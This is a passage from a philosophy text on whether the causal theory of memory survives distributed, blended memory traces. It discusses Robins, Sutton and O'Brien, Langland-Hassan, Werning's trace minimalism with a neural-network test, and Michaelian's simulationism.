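- have been left by that experience in a state, or a series of states, that helps to produce the present representation.

These conditions are too weak, as Martin and Deutscher showed with a story about relearning. Kent has an accident and describes it to a friend, Gray. A second accident then destroys all Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells Kent what happened. Kent later forgets this conversation but can still describe the first accident. Kent observed the accident and now represents it accurately. The accident is also a cause of the representation, because without it Gray would have had nothing to tell him. But most people would say Kent does not remember the accident.

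Martin and Deutscher therefore required that the state left by the original experience help cause the later recall. Kent's present state came from Gray, so it does not qualify. An experience can also leave the wrong sort of state. For example, an event might make someone so suggestible that they later believe whatever anyone tells them about it. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher also required the state to be a structural analogue of the event. Most philosophers now consider that too specific a claim about the brain and require only a memory trace.

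The theory does not require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher described a painter who believes a scene is imaginary, although it comes from the painter's childhood. In their view, the painter is remembering it.

### Robins and the blended party

In 2016 the philosopher Sarah Robins argued that this theory conflicts with distributed traces. The argument has three premises:

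1. Only their causal histories distinguish remembering an event from relearning about it, so the theory needs traces with individual histories.
2. Distributed traces of similar events blend together in the same network.
3. Blended traces do not keep individual histories.

If so, a philosopher can accept the causal theory or distributed traces, but not both. Robins did not say which to give up. She was criticizing Sven Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian, who had each tried to combine the two. Both relied on Sutton's *Philosophy and memory traces* (1998), which defends models that blend memories in storage and reconstruct them at recall.

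Robins gives the example of a person who goes to a friend's birthday party at a restaurant and drinks wine. The person's memory network has a node for each of these features, and the party strengthens the links between them. If the person tries to recall their last party soon afterwards, activity spreads from "party" along the strongest links, which are still those for wine, birthday and restaurant, so the recollection is accurate. Later, the person drinks wine at a gallery opening and goes to a restaurant for a work dinner. These events change the same links, and the pattern for the party gradually fades. Even the accurate recollection has an unclear source, because if the person often goes to parties with wine, any of those parties could have contributed that detail.

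The nodes in this example stand for recognisable features, so two parties can share the node for "party" without sharing every link. Suppose that ten parties had wine and each added 0.1 to the link between "party" and "wine", giving it a strength of 1. If recall requires a strength of 0.5, leaving out any one party does not prevent recall, although each contributed a tenth of the link. If only one of the parties had a pianist, the link between "party" and "pianist" comes entirely from that party. One detail of a recollection can therefore have a single source while another detail from the same store has ten.

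### Remembering and relearning with the same weight

Robins's third premise could mean either that nobody can discover a blended trace's history or that the trace has no history. Kent's story illustrates the difference. In this example, one weight stores a detail of the accident and follows the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a desired output of 1. The table shows the weight in three versions of the story. In the first version, the second accident does no harm and Gray says nothing.

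| Version | After the first accident | After the second accident | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent keeps the memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kent loses it all, and Gray retells it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kent loses most of it, and Gray retells it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The first two versions end with the same weight, so examining Kent's brain afterwards could not distinguish them. Yet Kent remembers the detail in the first version and has relearned it in the second. The causal theory allows for this difference because it makes remembering depend on what happened, not on what anyone can detect. The painter who does not recognise a memory is another such case.

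Two inspectors with identical weights are a problem for the view that beliefs are distinct present states, but a theory about the past can allow two versions of Kent to have identical weights.

In the third version, the original experience and Gray's account interact. Without the 0.1 that remains of the old trace, Gray's account would have raised the weight to 0.5 instead of 0.55, so the trace makes a difference of only 0.05. If recall requires a weight of 0.52, Kent needs both the old trace and the retelling, as an AND unit needs both inputs, and the recollection can't be divided into a share for each. But the accident still makes a difference through a state that it left in Kent's brain, which is what Martin and Deutscher required.

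To measure this difference, we have to imagine removing the old trace while keeping Gray's account. Removing the accident would also remove the account, and the result would be 0. That larger difference includes the route through Gray, so we cannot use it to distinguish remembering from relearning. The causal theory requires an influence along a particular route, but that influence does not have to be an additive share.

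Robins's best answer is that such an influence may be too easy to find. If each new experience shrinks older traces by a tenth, 50 of them leave about 0.5% of the original trace. If any influence counts, a person could be remembering a party that contributed almost nothing to the recollection, along with every other party that strengthened the same links. If only a large influence counts, many ordinary recollections of familiar kinds of event will not count as remembering. The theory also has to explain which event a person is remembering. A trace that comes from one event identifies that event, but as Langland-Hassan points out, when a trace comes from ten events, knowing that it produced the recollection does not tell us which of the ten the person remembers.

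### Traces that several events share

Sutton and O'Brien (2023) argue in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory* that traces can be distributed, have content, and still fit a causal theory. In reply to Robins, they question whether the theory needs a unique and distinguishable connection from each experience to its recollection. Perhaps some causal connection is enough, together with a suitable relation between the content of the experience and the content of the recollection.

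A cause doesn't have to be unique, so critics seem too quick to object that a theory without a requirement of appropriate causation is no longer a causal theory. But the relaxed requirement would again allow relearning to count as remembering, because Kent's accident has some causal connection, through Gray, to Kent's later description, and the contents match. Sutton and O'Brien would also have to require that the connection run through a state that the experience left in the person. With that addition, their proposal fits the third version of Kent's story well, although it still does not settle which of several similar parties someone remembers.

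Langland-Hassan calls a memory trace monogamous if it comes from one event and lets a person remember only that event, and promiscuous if several events shape it and it helps the person remember all of them. Promiscuous traces are reused across memories, much as a theatre company reuses props across scenes. The same trace may supply the kitchen in two different memories.

He supports this view with everyday examples of forgetting. He remembers cooking saag paneer six months ago because he has done it only once. He cannot remember first cooking steel-cut oatmeal three months ago because he has cooked it about once a week since. If the brain kept a separate trace for each occasion, it would be odd for later breakfasts to make the first one unavailable. If each new trace deleted the previous one, someone who had watched *The Godfather* 15 times should know it no better than someone who had watched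 it once.

Langland-Hassan suggests that repeating an activity removes the belief that one has done it only once, which he calls a one-off belief. Cooking saag paneer caused him to form such a belief. When he remembers the occasion, he combines this belief with reusable traces of his kitchen, pans and ingredients. All the traces may be older than the event, since he had seen his wife make the dish several times before. The belief supplies the causal link to the event. Relearning does not count as remembering, because the one-off belief would then come from somebody else's testimony.

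This proposal saves the causal theory by making a belief the causal link instead of a trace, but the belief also has to be stored. If the brain stores beliefs in superposed weights, the argument of Ramsey and colleagues applies to the one-off belief too. Langland-Hassan assumes that there is a fact about whether a person has retained a particular belief, which Ramsey and colleagues deny. The proposal is therefore safest if the belief becomes active as a separate step during recall, as in the version of Clouseau's inference that used what he believed about the hotel.

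Blended storage may also explain the forgetting without any such belief. Each breakfast strengthens the memory of what all the breakfasts have in common, while crosstalk from the others interferes with the details of any one. General knowledge of how to make oatmeal would improve as the first time became harder to recall. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by convincing people that they had done something only once when they had done it many times. If recall depends on believing that an event happened only once, this should make an occasion seem easier to remember, though false confidence would be hard to tell apart from real recall.

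The one-off belief cannot explain how people remember one of several events that they know to be similar. Langland-Hassan accepts this limit and argues that there must be at least one other kind of suitable causal link.

### A causal link with little content

The philosopher Markus Werning holds that a memory is causally linked to the individual event, but that the trace linking them contains much less than was supposed. On this view, called trace minimalism, an experience leaves only sparse information about the brain activity it involved. During recall, the brain combines this trace with general knowledge, and the result represents the event, though the trace alone does not.

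In *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past*, Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network that remembers images of two-digit numbers. The network compresses each image into a list of features, deletes a random fraction of them, and stores the rest as the trace. At recall, a transformer fills in the missing features. It had learned from numbers divisible by three, so it could use one digit as evidence about the other. For instance, a 1 can only go with a 2, 5 or 8.

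The researchers called a trace minimal if a classifier could reliably identify the digits only after the transformer had completed the trace. They set the standard for a single digit at 80% accuracy. The network could delete up to 62% of the features and still meet this standard with completion, compared with 25% without it. For whole numbers, where the standard was 64%, it could delete 63% with completion. Accuracy without completion was about 10% at that point. Accuracy was about 19% lower for numbers that broke the rule than for those that followed it, and completed images tended to look more typical than the originals.

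These results show that a recollection can depend on an event even if most of its detail comes from general knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the trace has no content. A trace with 62% of its features deleted still has the other 38%, and the transformer recovers the number from these and what it learned about other numbers. Whether the trace "represents" the digits depends on which classifier is used and how accurate it is required to be.

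The model also avoids the problem that Robins raised, because it keeps each trace as a separate list. The traces do not blend, and each comes from exactly one image. A harder test would be to store many of these sparse traces in the same weights and check whether the network could still recover each one. Sparse traces would probably interfere with each other less than full ones, but they would retain less information to distinguish similar events.

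### Remembering without a causal requirement

In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Michaelian abandons the causal theory's account of what distinguishes remembering an event from merely imagining it. On his new view, simulationism, to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past, using a system that works properly and aims to represent that past. The system may use traces, but none of its information has to come from the remembered event.

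This removes the conflict with blended traces, because the theory no longer requires a recollection to be connected to one experience. But it also implies that Kent does remember the accident. Michaelian at first struggled to exclude relearning and later decided that it should count as remembering. He also holds that people can remember an event they were present for but did not experience.

Langland-Hassan objects that people would then remember far too much. He can see from his exercise log that he exercised 459 days ago. He has owned the same running shoes for two years and can accurately picture tying them. If remembering requires nothing more, he remembers tying them on that day. Michaelian could accept this, since the theory is meant to follow the science of memory even where the results are surprising.

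A trip to the local grocery store is harder to dismiss. An hour later, most people can report what they did there, and they could not have done so without the trip, even if they already had everything they needed to imagine the store. Simulationists can agree that recent events usually influence recall in this way, and deny only that remembering requires it. They still have to explain how the influence of one visit survives among many others, which is the same problem that blended traces posed for the causal theory.

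The distinction between remembering and relearning would also remain useful under another name. When two witnesses describe a robbery, a court needs to know whether the second witness's description comes from seeing the robbery or from hearing the first witness's account. Both descriptions may be accurate, and both may come from a reliable system for imagining the past, but the second is independent evidence only if it comes from seeing the robbery.
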